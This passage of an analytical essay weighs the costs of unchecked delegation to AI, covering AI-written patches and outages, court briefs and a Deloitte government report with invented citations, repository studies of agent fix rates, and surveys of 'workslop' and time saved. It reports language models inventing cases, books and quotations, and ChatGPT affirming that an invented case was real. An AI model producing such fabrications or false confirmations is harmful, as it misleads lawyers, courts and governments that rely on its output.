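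In this account, the AI may have been right about every flaw, but people failed to establish whether the repair would break something else. Amit Shah, who runs an AI company, told Forlini that the person who approves a patch "sees a recommendation, not the systems it touches". Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance said that staff don't always have time to test every update fully, because there are so many and attackers can exploit the known flaws in the meantime. Bank of America had 3,000 employees working on flaws exposed by Anthropic's Mythos model and had hired 1,000 contractors to help.

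Skipping a test can be reasonable in these conditions. A bank that waits two weeks to test a patch may lose more to a break-in than it would to a few hours of failed payments. Steinhauer compares installing the patch untested to closing a cracked bridge for repairs, which disrupts traffic but is better than a collapse. Nobody has shown that the engineers accepted AI-written patches without reading them. Forlini treats the division of responsibility between people and AI as an open question.

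This distinction is easily lost in retelling. *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) attributes the outages to AI in its headline, but the article is about updates meant to protect systems against AI-assisted attacks. A manager who read only the headline might restrict AI coding tools, when testing patches faster would be more useful.

### Court filings that cite invented cases

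Failures in legal work are easier to attribute. A cited judgment either exists or it doesn't, and a judge who penalises a lawyer usually publishes an account of what the lawyer did.

The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's claim against an airline in a federal court in New York. In 2023 the passenger's lawyers filed a brief that cited several decisions ChatGPT had made up. One lawyer had done the research with ChatGPT, and a colleague had signed the brief without looking up the cases. The airline's lawyers said they could not find the cases. When the court asked for the decisions, the passenger's lawyers filed texts that ChatGPT had also written.

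The first lawyer had tried to check one of the cases by asking ChatGPT whether it was real, and the answer was yes. This did not verify the case, because the answer came from the same source as the citation and neither depended on a record of actual judgments. A search of a legal database would have taken a few minutes. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. The airline's lawyers and the court had also spent time looking for decisions that did not exist, which takes longer than finding real ones because a searcher first has to rule out a misprinted name or number.

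The lawyer told the court that he had not known ChatGPT could invent cases. If so, his failure came more from misjudging the tool than from weak incentives to check its output. That excuse is much less believable now, yet such filings continue. Damien Charlotin, a legal scholar who keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-invented material, had recorded more than 1,000 by the spring of 2026. Many of them concern people who represented themselves and may have lacked the training and legal database subscriptions to check properly. The database includes only inventions that somebody noticed, and it doesn't count the filings in which lawyers used AI without mishap, so it can't be used to calculate a failure rate.

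In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (February 2026), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, found that a lawyer had used AI to draft much of a reply brief and had not checked the result, which contained invented quotations and misstated the law. The court ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500. The judges were also dissatisfied with the lawyer's explanations and indicated that a prompt and candid admission would have led to a lighter penalty.

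An invented quotation is harder to catch than an invented case. If the case is real, a search for its name will succeed, and only someone who looks for the passage in the judgment will discover the problem. A real passage that does not support the lawyer's argument is even harder to catch, because the reader has to understand both the passage and the argument. A firm that checks only whether the cases it cites exist will therefore stop the most embarrassing errors but may miss those that mislead a judge.

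These checks take much less work than finding the root cause of an outage, and the lawyer personally bears the penalties, yet people still skip them. So the effort of checking and weak incentives cannot fully explain unverified delegation, although a fine of a few thousand dollars may matter little compared with the hours a lawyer saves over a year.

### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

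In Australia, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations paid the consulting firm Deloitte about A$440,000 to review the system that automatically penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. The department published the report in July 2025. Christopher Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited a book he had never heard of, attributed to one of his colleagues. The book did not exist, and he also found other invented references and a made-up quotation from a federal court judgment.

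Deloitte issued a corrected version in October. In it, the firm disclosed that it had used a tool based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the first version had not mentioned, and cut the reference list from 141 sources to 127. Deloitte confirmed that some footnotes and references were wrong but did not publicly attribute them to AI or say who or what produced each one. AI is probably the explanation, because language models are known to make up books and quotations like those in the first version.

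Searching a library catalogue would have exposed the invented book, and reading the judgment would have exposed the false quotation. Deloitte's authors and reviewers did not make these checks, or did not make them thoroughly, and the department published the report without noticing the errors. The person who caught them had no part in the contract, but he knew the field well enough to find a title implausible, which a general reader would not have done.

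The department and Deloitte both maintained that the corrections did not change the report's findings or recommendations. They may be right, since a finding can be sound even when a footnote is wrong. But Rudge argued that the original claims were not based on any particular source, because the new version sometimes replaced one invented reference with several real ones. If he is right, someone wrote the conclusions first and looked for support afterwards, and correcting the footnotes did not make up for the missing investigation.

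Deloitte refunded the last instalment of its fee. Australian taxpayers paid the rest, and Rudge did the checking for nothing.

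## Do AI-assisted changes fail more often?

Researchers can use public code repositories to count failures across thousands of projects. On GitHub, the largest site for hosting code, many coding agents open pull requests under their own name or leave a recognisable mark, and anyone can see whether somebody later reverted or repaired the change. Three studies between July and September 2026 used these records, all drawing on AIDev, a public collection of nearly a million pull requests from five agents: OpenAI's Codex, Cognition's Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Anthropic's Claude Code. Agents look better than people, worse, or about the same, depending on the agent and on what the researchers count as a failure.

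### Reverts

In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) collected 37,623 pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025, 33,596 opened by agents and 4,027 by people. All came from projects with more than 100 GitHub stars, a rough measure of popularity. Kraishan tracked the merged changes for 90 days.

| Author | Merged changes | Counted as reverted | Odds relative to humans (95% confidence interval) |
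|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 3,035 | 11.5% | – |
| OpenAI Codex | 17,756 | 6.1% | 0.50 (0.44–0.57) |
| Devin | 2,185 | 14.5% | 1.31 (1.11–1.54) |
| GitHub Copilot | 2,094 | 12.5% | 1.10 (0.93–1.31) |
| Cursor | 946 | 11.4% | 1.00 (0.79–1.25) |
| Claude Code | 267 | 10.5% | 0.90 (0.60–1.36) |

The odds are the share of changes that teams reverted divided by the share they kept. Codex's odds are 6.1/93.9, half the human odds of 11.5/88.5. The small differences between humans and Copilot, Cursor or Claude Code could easily be due to chance. These agents may still differ from humans, since Claude Code's true odds could plausibly be 40% lower than the human odds or 36% higher.

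To detect reverts, Kraishan used a program that took the file each merged pull request had changed most, fetched the later commits (saved changes) to that file, and looked for messages worded like a revert. This misses bad code that teams rewrite without such a message, and it can pick up the revert of somebody else's change. If ten pull requests mainly edit the same settings file and the team then reverts one of them, all ten may count as reverted. The percentages are therefore doubtful estimates of how often teams undo a change. Comparing them across authors is safer, but only if agents and people edit equally busy files, and the files that Copilot edited had fewer later commits than those that people edited.

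The human and agent pull requests also come from partly different projects. Kraishan took the human pull requests from 810 projects where agents were also active. Only 9,750 of the agent pull requests came from those projects, so at least 8,006 of Codex's merged changes (45%) come from projects with no human pull requests in the sample. If those projects rarely revert anything, that will lower Codex's revert rate regardless of the quality of its code.

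A bigger problem is that users choose which tasks to give an agent. Suppose teams revert 5% of simple changes and 20% of difficult ones, whoever wrote them. If 90% of the agent's changes are simple but only half of people's are, teams will revert 6.5% of the agent's changes and 12.5% of people's. The agent appears to fail about half as often, although it is no better at either kind of work. Even if teams reverted its changes a fifth more often in both groups, its overall rate would be only 7.8%. Kraishan acknowledges the problem and suggests that people may give agents bounded, well-specified tasks. Investigating a fault that nobody understands yet is not that kind of task, so a good record on bounded tasks is weak evidence about how well agents investigate.

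Finally, the revert rates cover only changes that teams merged. Teams merged 83% of Codex's pull requests in this sample, 76% of the human ones, 54% of Devin's and 43% of Copilot's. A company that merged everything its agents proposed could see different revert rates. However, rejected changes are not always bad. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) describes an analysis by Peralta and colleagues of 717 agent pull requests, in which only 35.7% of the rejections were due to the agent failing at its task.

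### Follow-up fixes

Teams often repair a faulty change instead of reverting it. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) looked for such repairs after 6,774 merged agent pull requests and 5,044 merged human ones, all from projects with at least 500 stars.

The researchers first collected possible fixes, meaning pull requests that the same project merged within 30 days, that AIDev classifies as fixes, and that edited at least one of the same substantive files. Two of them then read 50 pairs of changes to decide whether the later change fixed a problem the earlier one had introduced, and they agreed on 45. Claude Opus 4.8 classified the remaining 4,716 pairs. A researcher checked a fresh sample and found that about 90% of the fixes the model had identified were real.

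Of the agent merges that the researchers could follow for 30 days, 22.9% had a possible fix, but only 4.5% had one that they confirmed by reading the changes. Most later fixes to the same file therefore did not repair the earlier change, and Kraishan's revert counts may well include similar false matches.

Over the same period, 74 of 2,012 agent merges (3.68%) needed a confirmed fix, compared with 95 of 4,063 human merges (2.34%), a difference of about 13 per 1,000 merges. To keep a project that fixes everything quickly from distorting the comparison, the researchers compared agents and people within each of the 218 projects that had both, and combined the results. The odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents, with a confidence interval from 1.10 to 2.39.

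This is better evidence than the revert rates, because the comparison stays within projects and somebody judged whether each fix was related, but it has the same weakness about tasks. The higher number could also be partly because agents make repairs easier. A developer who notices a small fault in an agent's work can have the agent fix it the same afternoon, while the repair of a similar fault in human work might come two months later, outside the 30 days. The same agent opened 69.6% of the repairs to agents' merges, and people opened 27.4%. These figures don't show who found the faults, since a person may have noticed one and told the agent to fix it.

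Codex had the highest rate of confirmed fixes of the five agents, at 5.5%, and the lowest rate of reverts in Kraishan's data. These results are compatible, since a team that repairs faults quickly has less need to revert changes. But a manager who chose an agent by either rate alone could easily be misled.

### Bugs traced back to their source

Mazloomzadeh and colleagues studied popular Python projects, using data up to November 2025. For each project and period, they drew equal numbers of merged pull requests from agents and humans, 2,275 of each in total. To trace bugs to their source, they searched the projects' histories for commits whose messages contained words such as "bug", "crash" or "fix". For each fix, an algorithm called SZZ found the commit that had last changed the lines the fix altered, and labelled that commit as the source of the bug.

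The researchers divided the time between each project's first and last agent pull requests into four equal periods. In all four, a smaller share of agent pull requests than of human ones contained a commit that SZZ had flagged as introducing a bug. The difference was statistically reliable only in the last period, and even then it was very small.

SZZ makes many mistakes. In an earlier evaluation cited in the study, the study's version of SZZ found 67% of the commits that had introduced bugs, but only 39% of the commits it flagged had introduced one. Errors like these make two groups look more alike than they are. Suppose that 10% of human changes and 16% of agent changes introduce a bug. If SZZ performs on the human changes as it did in that evaluation, and wrongly flags bug-free changes at the same rate in both groups, it will flag about 17% of the human changes and 20% of the agent ones.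 A true ratio of 1.6 would then look like 1.2. But random errors would not normally make the worse group look better, so the study is still some evidence against a large disadvantage for agents.

The share of agent pull requests that SZZ flagged as introducing bugs fell between the second and third parts. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues suggest that developers had learned how to use and review agents' work, or that the agents had improved. The share may also have fallen because the later changes had been in use for less time, so people had found fewer of their bugs.

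The choice of task could also affect how often changes fail. Agents in the study worked most often on documentation, dependency updates and tests, and a mistake in documentation can mislead a reader but will rarely crash a program.

All three samples are old for this field. Agents started 17% of pull requests on GitHub in March 2026 and more than 40% in September, according to *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026), which draws on GitHub's *Octoverse* (2026). Today's agents are much more capable than those of mid-2025, which should lower the failure rate on any given task. But people probably give them harder tasks and have less time to review each result, so the overall rate could have moved in either direction.

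### Speed and stability in companies

Evidence from companies comes mostly from surveys and covers whole services, so it can't link a failure to a particular change. DORA, a research programme at Google Cloud, surveys people who develop software. In its *2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development*, 90% of respondents used AI at work, so the useful comparison is between heavier and lighter users.

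DORA asks what percentage of changes to the live system degrade the service and need a repair, and what percentage of releases were unplanned and made to fix a bug that users could see. Respondents choose from broad ranges. About 36% put their rate of failed changes at 8% or less, and 38% put it above 16%. Because services vary so much and people estimate instead of counting, these answers can show a general tendency but can't measure AI's effect precisely.

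DORA's main estimate, quoted by the analyst firm RedMonk (2025), is that if two people have the same traits, environment and processes, the one who has adopted more AI will tend to report greater personal effectiveness and better organisational performance, but also less stable software. Within a year, the link between AI and throughput (how much a team delivers, and how fast) had changed from negative to positive, but the link with instability remained. Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget (2025) that he was not surprised that throughput improved first, because there is always pressure to move faster.

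Google sells AI tools, so it has no obvious interest in reporting that AI use is associated with instability, which makes the finding more believable. The finding is still a correlation, and teams under pressure to deliver may both adopt more AI and break more things. Instability is also not inevitable, since nearly 40% of respondents belonged to groups that did well on both speed and stability.

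Making more changes can also produce more incidents, even if each change is no riskier. If a company makes 200 changes a month and 5% of them fail, it has 10 failures. If agents help it make 400 changes and the rate stays at 5%, it has 20. An engineer on call will see twice as many failures and may conclude that AI writes worse code. *Who Finishes the Job?* and the other repository studies measure the failure rate per change, which is the right figure for judging the code, but the total matters to the people who keep the service running.

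Reports often confuse these two quantities. A blog post, *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (2026), attributes three figures to a DORA report on the return from AI. Incidents per pull request rise by 242%, monthly incidents rise by nearly 60%, and the share of changes that fail rises from 5% to 6%. If the first two figures described the same teams, the number of pull requests would have fallen by more than half (1.6 / 3.42 = 0.47). The post also credits AI with more output, so the figures probably come from different samples. The third comes from a cost-benefit model and shouldn't be read as a count of real failures. It is also a much smaller increase than the 242% figure, which people are more likely to repeat.

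### Builds that fail and recover

CircleCI sells a service that builds and tests code automatically, so its figures come from logs instead of people's estimates. In 2023 and 2024, roughly 85% of the automatic runs succeeded on main branches, the shared versions of code that teams normally release. In February 2026, CircleCI (2026) reported that this rate had fallen to 70.8%, the lowest in more than five years. It also reported that a typical team took 72 minutes to repair a broken main branch, 13% longer than a year before.

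The success rate covers every run on the main branch, whether a person or AI wrote the code, so the drop does not prove that AI-generated code breaks more often, although CircleCI presented it as proof. AI is a plausible cause, since CircleCI's *The 2026 State of Software Delivery* (2026) found that activity on the median team's feature branches had risen by 15% while activity on its main branch had fallen by 7%. But stricter tests or unreliable test machines would also lower the success rate.

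The rate then recovered to 76.7% in the second quarter, CircleCI reported in July, so the 70.8% figure no longer describes the current state of AI-written code. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem*, published in the company's newsletter (Confident Commit, 2026), reports that by August success rates had recovered from the five-year low and teams were repairing broken main branches sooner, based on more than 22 million runs. Teams were also running more checks in each run, which would normally cause more failures, so the recovery is probably real.

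Delivery did not speed up as much as development. Between the first quarter and August, the number of workflows active on a typical day rose by 40% on feature branches and 17% on main branches. The median main-branch workflow still ran about 1.7 times a day. The newsletter suggests that teams are using their new capacity to start work faster than they can finish it.

These counts also need careful interpretation. *More code, less delivery*, a critique of CircleCI's annual report, points out that automatic runs averaged only six seconds in the top 5% of teams, the group the company held up as a success. That is hardly enough time to compile a program and test it properly, so some of the busiest teams may be running trivial jobs very often.

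A failed run also differs from an outage because it means a test caught something, often before the change reached users. A low success rate can be a sign of bad changes, good tests or both. The most harmful mistakes pass the tests. The retry code in the invented online shop did, so it would have counted as a success in CircleCI's data.

*AI-generated changes create review bottlenecks in software delivery* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers a report by JetBrains, another company that sells tools to developers, in which teams describe pressure on reviews and concerns about reliability. Their answers are useful evidence that reviewers feel overloaded, but much weaker evidence that AI causes failures, because a respondent can blame AI for an incident without having traced it to a particular change. JetBrains also has an interest in the result, because a worried manager is more likely to buy a tool that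 promises to help.

### Whether anyone checked

All of this evidence records, at best, that somebody used AI. It doesn't record whether a person checked the result, so we can't use it to separate the effect of using AI from the effect of not checking the result.

Suppose that 6% of a company's AI-written changes fail. Checking may make no difference, with checked and unchecked changes both failing 6% of the time. Or half of the changes may get a proper check and fail 2% of the time, while the other half get none and fail 10% of the time, which also averages 6%. In the first case the company could save money by dropping the checks, but in the second case dropping them would raise its failure rate to 10%.

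The human baseline has a similar problem, because it can include code written by AI. The researchers identify an agent's pull request by its account, its branch name or a note in its text. The engineer in the online shop copied code from a chatbot and opened the pull request personally, so the researchers in all three studies would have counted it as human work. Unverified delegation can therefore raise the failure rate in both groups, and a small gap between agents and humans may mean only that both groups include it.

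Code review records don't reliably show whether anyone checked an agent's work. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite a finding by Duma and colleagues that 61.4% of agent pull requests have no recorded human review. In the analysis by Peralta and colleagues, only 15.4% of merged agent pull requests had needed human feedback or corrections. When a pull request is merged without comments, the developer may have tested the work thoroughly before opening it, or a reviewer may have approved it without reading it.

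The amount of review is no better as a measure. Across all projects, Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that agent merges that later needed a fix had received slightly less review. The pattern reversed when they compared merges within the same project and allowed for the number of files. A merge with ten times as many review comments and similar items had 2.4 times the odds of needing a fix, and one with ten times as many commits had 6.1 times the odds. Difficult changes attract more discussion and also go wrong more often, so the number of comments partly measures how hard the task was.

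These counts are especially likely to miss failed investigations. All three studies link a failure to its source through the code that both changes touched. Kraishan uses the most-edited file, Takerngsaksiri and colleagues use any shared file, and Mazloomzadeh and colleagues use the altered lines. This works when an engineer has found the right place and made a mistake there. After a wrong diagnosis, the engineer changes the wrong place, and the person who eventually finds the real cause will often repair different code. If the shop's team had only fixed its sales report and left the retries in the code, none of the three methods would have linked that repair to the pull request, and the useless change would have looked like a success.

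In the repository data from popular open-source projects in 2025, merged agent changes probably needed follow-up fixes at most about 2.4 times as often as human changes, the top of the confidence interval. After accounting for task difficulty, they may have needed fixes no more often. These results are hard to reconcile with claims that agents were flooding these projects with broken code. They don't justify a company's decision to stop checking agent changes, because the projects had already rejected a large share of what agents proposed, and nobody knows how the rejected changes would have performed.

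Measuring the effect of checking would require different data. A company could require evidence for the diagnosis in a randomly chosen half of its AI-written bug fixes and let its engineers handle the other half as usual. It could then count the faults that came back in each half, including those that someone later fixed in a different file.

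## Who bears the cost, and how large is it?

The repository studies count faulty changes, but one faulty change may take up five minutes of a colleague's time while another stops a shop from taking orders. The measured output of the person who delegated may also not reflect the harm. In the invented online shop, the engineer on duty had a fix in production within the hour, so a manager who counted closed tickets or merged pull requests would have considered the afternoon productive.

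### How the costs arise

The burden usually falls first on whoever receives the work, and the sender's records show only the time saved. *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues, 2026) asked Microsoft employees what they consider good and bad practice when a colleague uses AI on work that reaches them. Of the roughly 990 people whose answers were analysed, 187 (18.9%) complained that the work had moved to the recipient. One resented doing "more work understanding what they're sending than they spent creating it". Fourteen objected to notes asking the reader to verify AI-generated content, which warn the reader but leave them all the checking. These figures are counts of people who raised each complaint, and the problems themselves may be more or less common.

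Next comes the load on reviewers. *Queue & AI* (2026), a mathematical model of AI in workflows, warns that average time savings overstate an organisation's gains when rework moves to someone else. It recommends that researchers report the full spread of times, and an invented reviewer shows why. Suppose 0.8 requests arrive per hour, at random moments, and each takes exactly one hour to review. A standard formula gives the average wait before a review begins:

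wait = *λ* × *q* / (2 × (1 − *λ* × *t*)),

where *λ* is the number of arrivals per hour, *t* the average review time and *q* the average of the squared review times. Here the wait is 0.8 × 1 / (2 × 0.2) = 2 hours. After the team adopts AI, 90% of requests take half an hour and 10% take five hours, because the reviewer has to redo the investigation. The average review is now slightly shorter, at 0.95 hours, but *q* rises to 2.725 and the wait to 4.5 hours. Colleagues who did their own investigations wait in the same queue.

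When a wrong diagnosis gets past review, people investigate the wrong problem. If three engineers spend a day looking for a network fault that doesn't exist, they log three person-days of network maintenance. The original ticket may stay closed, since whoever finds the real cause will often open a new one.

If the mistake causes an incident, customers and the staff on call bear the consequences. The shop's lost orders would appear in its sales figures. Someone writing a hasty incident report might name only the sales query that started the trouble and leave out the retry code that prolonged it. The extra maintenance work comes later still, when somebody has to change code that nobody understood at the time it was added, perhaps after its author has moved to another team.

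Losing trust in a sender affects how colleagues treat that person's future work. In the Microsoft survey, 149 people (15.0%) complained of unreviewed output, or of stock phrasing that they took as a sign of it. One respondent would "be on guard for any future work from that person". A colleague on guard also spends time checking correct answers. Niederhoffer and colleagues describe an engineer who left with two days' notice after colleagues' AI-generated code had filled the company's software with critical bugs. The cost of replacing the engineer would appear in the company's recruitment budget.

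Some of the lost trust comes from using AI at all, whether or not the employee checked the output. *Remember When Bosses Were Forcing Their Workers to Use AI?* (Tangermann, 2026) describes experiments in which supervisors decided whether to trust an employee's report without judging its quality. They trusted 68% of employees who had not used AI and 24% of those who had. A careful employee who discloses the use of AI may therefore lose as much trust as a careless one. This gives people a reason to hide their use of AI, which leaves recipients unaware that the work may need a closer check.

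### The workslop survey

The most widely quoted estimate of the cost comes from *AI-Generated “Workslop” Is Destroying Productivity* (Niederhoffer, Kellerman and colleagues, 2025), a Harvard Business Review article on a survey by BetterUp, a coaching company, and Stanford University's Social Media Lab. They surveyed 1,150 full-time US desk workers in August and September 2025, and about 40% had received workslop in the previous month. Just under half of it passed between colleagues at the same level, according to Fortune (2025), while 18% of respondents had received it from people who reported to them and 16% from managers.

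Recipients estimated that each instance took them an average of one hour and 56 minutes. From these estimates and the recipients' own statements of their salaries, the researchers calculated a cost of $186 a month. BetterUp's *The hidden cost of workslop* specifies that this is the cost per affected employee, so for a company with 10,000 staff the annual cost is

10,000 × 0.40 × $186 × 12 = $8.9 million.

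BetterUp rounds this to $9 million. Niederhoffer and colleagues later put the share of recipients at 41%, which makes the total $9.15 million and probably explains why some reports say "over $9 million". Another leaflet, BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it’s costing millions*, describes the $186 as a cost "per employee". A reader who applied that to all 10,000 staff would get $22 million.

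The two-hour figure is a weak basis for this calculation. Respondents were recalling a particular instance that had affected their work, and people tend to remember the bad ones. Another result from the same survey suggests that two hours is not typical. Recipients estimated that 15.4% of the work they received was workslop, so someone who receives 100 documents and messages a month would get about 15 pieces of it and, at nearly two hours each, lose about 30 hours. A cost of $186 a month would then value that person's time at only about $6 an hour. Recipients also had to guess whether a colleague had used AI, and may have blamed AI for bad work that a person had written unaided.

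A more serious problem is that people also spent time on colleagues' poor work before AI. Alex Liebscher, one of the BetterUp researchers, told AB magazine that recipients spent only about 20 minutes of the nearly two hours because the sender had used AI. If that proportion holds throughout, the additional cost is about $32 a month per affected employee, or $1.5 million a year for the company.

Even the smaller figure does not subtract any time the sender saved. If AI saved the sender half an hour and the recipient spent an extra 20 minutes, the company saved ten minutes overall, although the recipient has good reason to be annoyed.

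BetterUp's $9 million estimate can't be a lower limit on what AI costs an employer, because it leaves out the sender's savings and makes little comparison with ordinary work. BetterUp calls the figure "a floor, not a ceiling" because it also excludes damaged relationships, staff turnover and lost trust. These costs may be substantial, since 42% of recipients came to see the sender as less trustworthy and 32% did not want to work with that person again.

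BetterUp also has a commercial interest in the result. In its leaflet, it names team trust and confidence with AI as the two factors that prevent workslop, adds that neither comes from a better AI tool, and recommends its own platform for developing them. Stanford's involvement is some reassurance about how the researchers collected the data, but both leaflets give the $9 million and omit the 20 minutes.

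### Later surveys

Niederhoffer and colleagues' 2026 article analyses the same 1,150 responses, so it is not a replication. Choudhuri and colleagues cite a survey of US desk workers, but it may come from the same research. In that survey, 38% had received workslop, and these workers estimated that it took up 3.4 hours of their time a month.

The closest thing to an independent check is a commercial survey by Founder Reports, which the radio station Q92.3 carried on its website. In April 2026, 45% of 2,078 employed Americans said they had fixed or redone a colleague's work that they believed relied too heavily on AI. Only 7% had done so regularly, while 22% had done so a few times and 16% once or twice. These results support the claim that the experience is common, but give less support to the claim that it has a large monthly cost for 40% of staff.

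Several software vendors have published larger numbers, but they measure something different. Zapier, which sells automation tools, surveyed more than 1,100 people who use AI in large companies. According to Tech Newsday's *Survey shows workers spend up to 4.5 hours a week* (2026), 92% say AI makes them more productive, and 58% spend at least three hours a week revising or redoing its output. These hours include people's work on their own drafts, which is often checking that a careful user should do anyway.

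The same applies to the figure in Accounting Today's *37% of AI time savings eroded by need to review and revise*. It comes from a survey by Workday, a business-software company, of 3,200 full-time employees at organisations with annual revenue of at least $100 million (Workday, 2026). By that estimate, a worker who saves ten hours keeps 6.3 of them, which is still a substantial gain.

In a survey by the careers site Zety, reported by Fair Play Talks, 49% of employees who encounter flawed AI work said they fix it themselves instead of flagging or rejecting it. The sender then never learns that anything was wrong, which helps explain why employers see so little of the cost. Some of the repair work now goes to outsiders. Southern (2026), in *Shopify CEO Warns AI 'Slop Grenades' Shift Work To Coworkers*, reports rising demand for AI clean-up on freelance marketplaces, where the cost appears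 on an invoice.

Estimates of the benefit also rely on workers' own reports. Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Time at Work*, surveyed 38,375 American adults in summer 2026. A third of workers said AI saved them at least an hour a week. The 9% who reported saving eight hours or more accounted for over half of all the hours saved, so the average is a poor guide to what any particular worker saves. The survey doesn't count time that users' colleagues lose.

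### Can people tell how much time AI saves them?

The best-known test of such estimates is a randomised trial by METR, the nonprofit that produced the time-horizon measurements. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) covers 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, and the researchers randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. When AI was allowed, the developers mainly used the code editor Cursor and the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

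The researchers measured the change in task time:

change = (average time with AI / average time without AI) − 1.

The developers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI. They had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after finishing, they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

This result is a poor guide to current use, because the tools are now far better and few developers know their code as well as these did. It also comes from projects with strict review, so it is weak evidence about unchecked work. The gap between how fast the developers thought they were and how fast they measurably were is more likely to last. If experienced developers can be wrong about whether a tool made them faster or slower, surveys of hours saved may be badly wrong too, and so may recipients' estimates of hours lost.

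METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the original developers and 4% less for the new ones. METR's wording, "a speedup of -18%", is easy to misread, and some reposts have presented the figures as a slowdown. The confidence intervals for the change in task time run from −38% to +9% for the original developers and from −15% to +9% for the new ones, so neither result rules out a small slowdown.

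METR considers the figures unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who did said they had withheld some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Withholding tasks can hide a large saving. For example, if a developer has eight two-hour tasks on which AI saves no time and two 20-hour tasks that AI cuts to two hours each, AI reduces the total from 56 hours to 20, a saving of 64%. If the developer withholds the two long tasks, the study finds no saving.

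METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged more people. Developers who ran several agents at once, or did other work while an agent ran, found it hard to say how long a task had taken. METR thinks the true time saving is probably larger than its estimates. It also thinks developers gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data very weak evidence for the size of the increase.

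In the first trial, developers reported their own time, including time spent on any changes that a reviewer requested. The result did not include the reviewer's time, so even a careful experiment of this kind leaves out some of the work that delegation passes on to other people.

### Costs in existing systems

The trial also stopped measuring once a task was finished, but poor code can create extra work for years. Anderson, Parker and Tan (2025), in *The Hidden Costs of Coding With Generative AI*, an article in MIT Sloan Management Review, examine this as technical debt, the future work that today's shortcuts make necessary. The principal is the work of fixing the code, and the interest is the extra effort that every later change takes until the code is fixed.

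Suppose an unchecked AI fix saves three hours today but adds 15 minutes to each later change in the same part of the program. After 12 changes, the time saved is gone. A busy team may make that many changes within a month, while a prototype may be discarded before then. Anderson and colleagues therefore consider AI-generated code relatively safe in new projects and risky in old systems with many undocumented dependencies. They see the greatest risk when inexperienced developers use it in such systems, because those developers are less likely to recognise a structural flaw.

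The article explains how the cost could arise but doesn't measure it. Anderson and colleagues base their conclusions on interviews with people in software development, a review of the trade press and their own economic modelling. In the model, performance rises briefly, and then technical debt outweighs the gain unless the company manages the debt. They also cite an analysis by the company GitClear, which found eight times as many duplicated blocks of code in 2024 as in 2020. Duplication makes code harder to maintain, since a developer who fixes a bug in one copy may leave it in the others, but a trend over four years can have many causes. Southwest Airlines' breakdown in 2022, which the article says cost over $750 million, shows how expensive technical debt can become, but it doesn't show how much of that debt AI adds.

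Some of the interviews are also out of date. One engineer complained that AI can't see what a company's existing code is like, but today's agents search and read the code before they edit it. Another developer expected AI to help reduce technical debt. An employer that uses agents to remove duplicated code and checks the results might lower its maintenance costs.

### The net value of a task

For a single task, the net value of delegation to the employer is roughly

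*N* = *S* − *V* − *L* − *E* × *H*.

*S* is the time the worker saves by delegating, *V* is the time the worker spends checking, and *L* is the extra time that reviewers and recipients spend on an ordinary task. *L* includes the effect of lost trust, because colleagues who trust the sender less take longer over the sender's next piece of work. *E* is the increase in the chance of a faulty result compared with manual work, and is negative if the AI makes fewer mistakes. *H* is the average harm from a faulty result, including wrong leads, incidents and later maintenance.

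Suppose delegating a diagnosis saves an engineer 60 minutes, the engineer skips the check, and the reviewer needs five extra minutes. If the chance of a wrong diagnosis rises by ten percentage points and each wrong one takes eight hours of other people's time, the employer gains 60 − 5 − 0.1 × 480 = 7 minutes on average. At ten hours per wrong diagnosis, the employer loses five minutes on average. The engineer saves an hour in both cases. Huang and colleagues analysed this divergence of interests.

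| Term | Best evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| *S*, time saved | The trials by Becker and colleagues and METR; the survey by Lazer and colleagues | Measured for coding with early-2025 tools; later figures suffer from selection or rely on self-reports |
| *V*, time spent checking | The Workday and Zapier surveys | Self-reported, and mixed with time spent correcting |
| *L*, recipients' and reviewers' extra time | The BetterUp survey | Recipients' estimates, with one rough comparison to work done without AI |
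| *E*, extra chance of a fault | Repository studies of follow-up fixes and reverts | Measured for merged AI changes, but not for unchecked ones |
| *H*, cost of a fault | Individual incidents | A guess |

Surveys don't fill the gap in *E*. The University of Melbourne researchers found that 66% of employees who use AI at work have relied on its output without evaluating it, but someone who did so once counts the same as someone who does it every day. *V* is hard to measure partly because checking has no clear end. Karen Feigh, a professor of cognitive engineering quoted in *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors* (Wilkins, 2026), points out that people usually know when they have finished making something, but a checker doesn't know whether any errors remain.

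*H* is the hardest term to estimate because a few very bad outcomes can account for most of the average. If one delegated task in 1,000 causes an outage that loses 1,000 hours, the average loss from outages is one hour per task. A study of 246 delegated tasks would have a 78% chance of including no outage, and its results would then include the time saved but not the largest loss.

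## Does expertise become worth more or less?

The gains and losses from delegation add up over many tasks, and they affect what employers will pay an expert and whether they will train new ones. AI could narrow the gap between workers by helping the less skilled most, or it could increase the advantage of people who can judge its output. It could also take over the expert's work altogether.

### Levelling, amplifying and replacing

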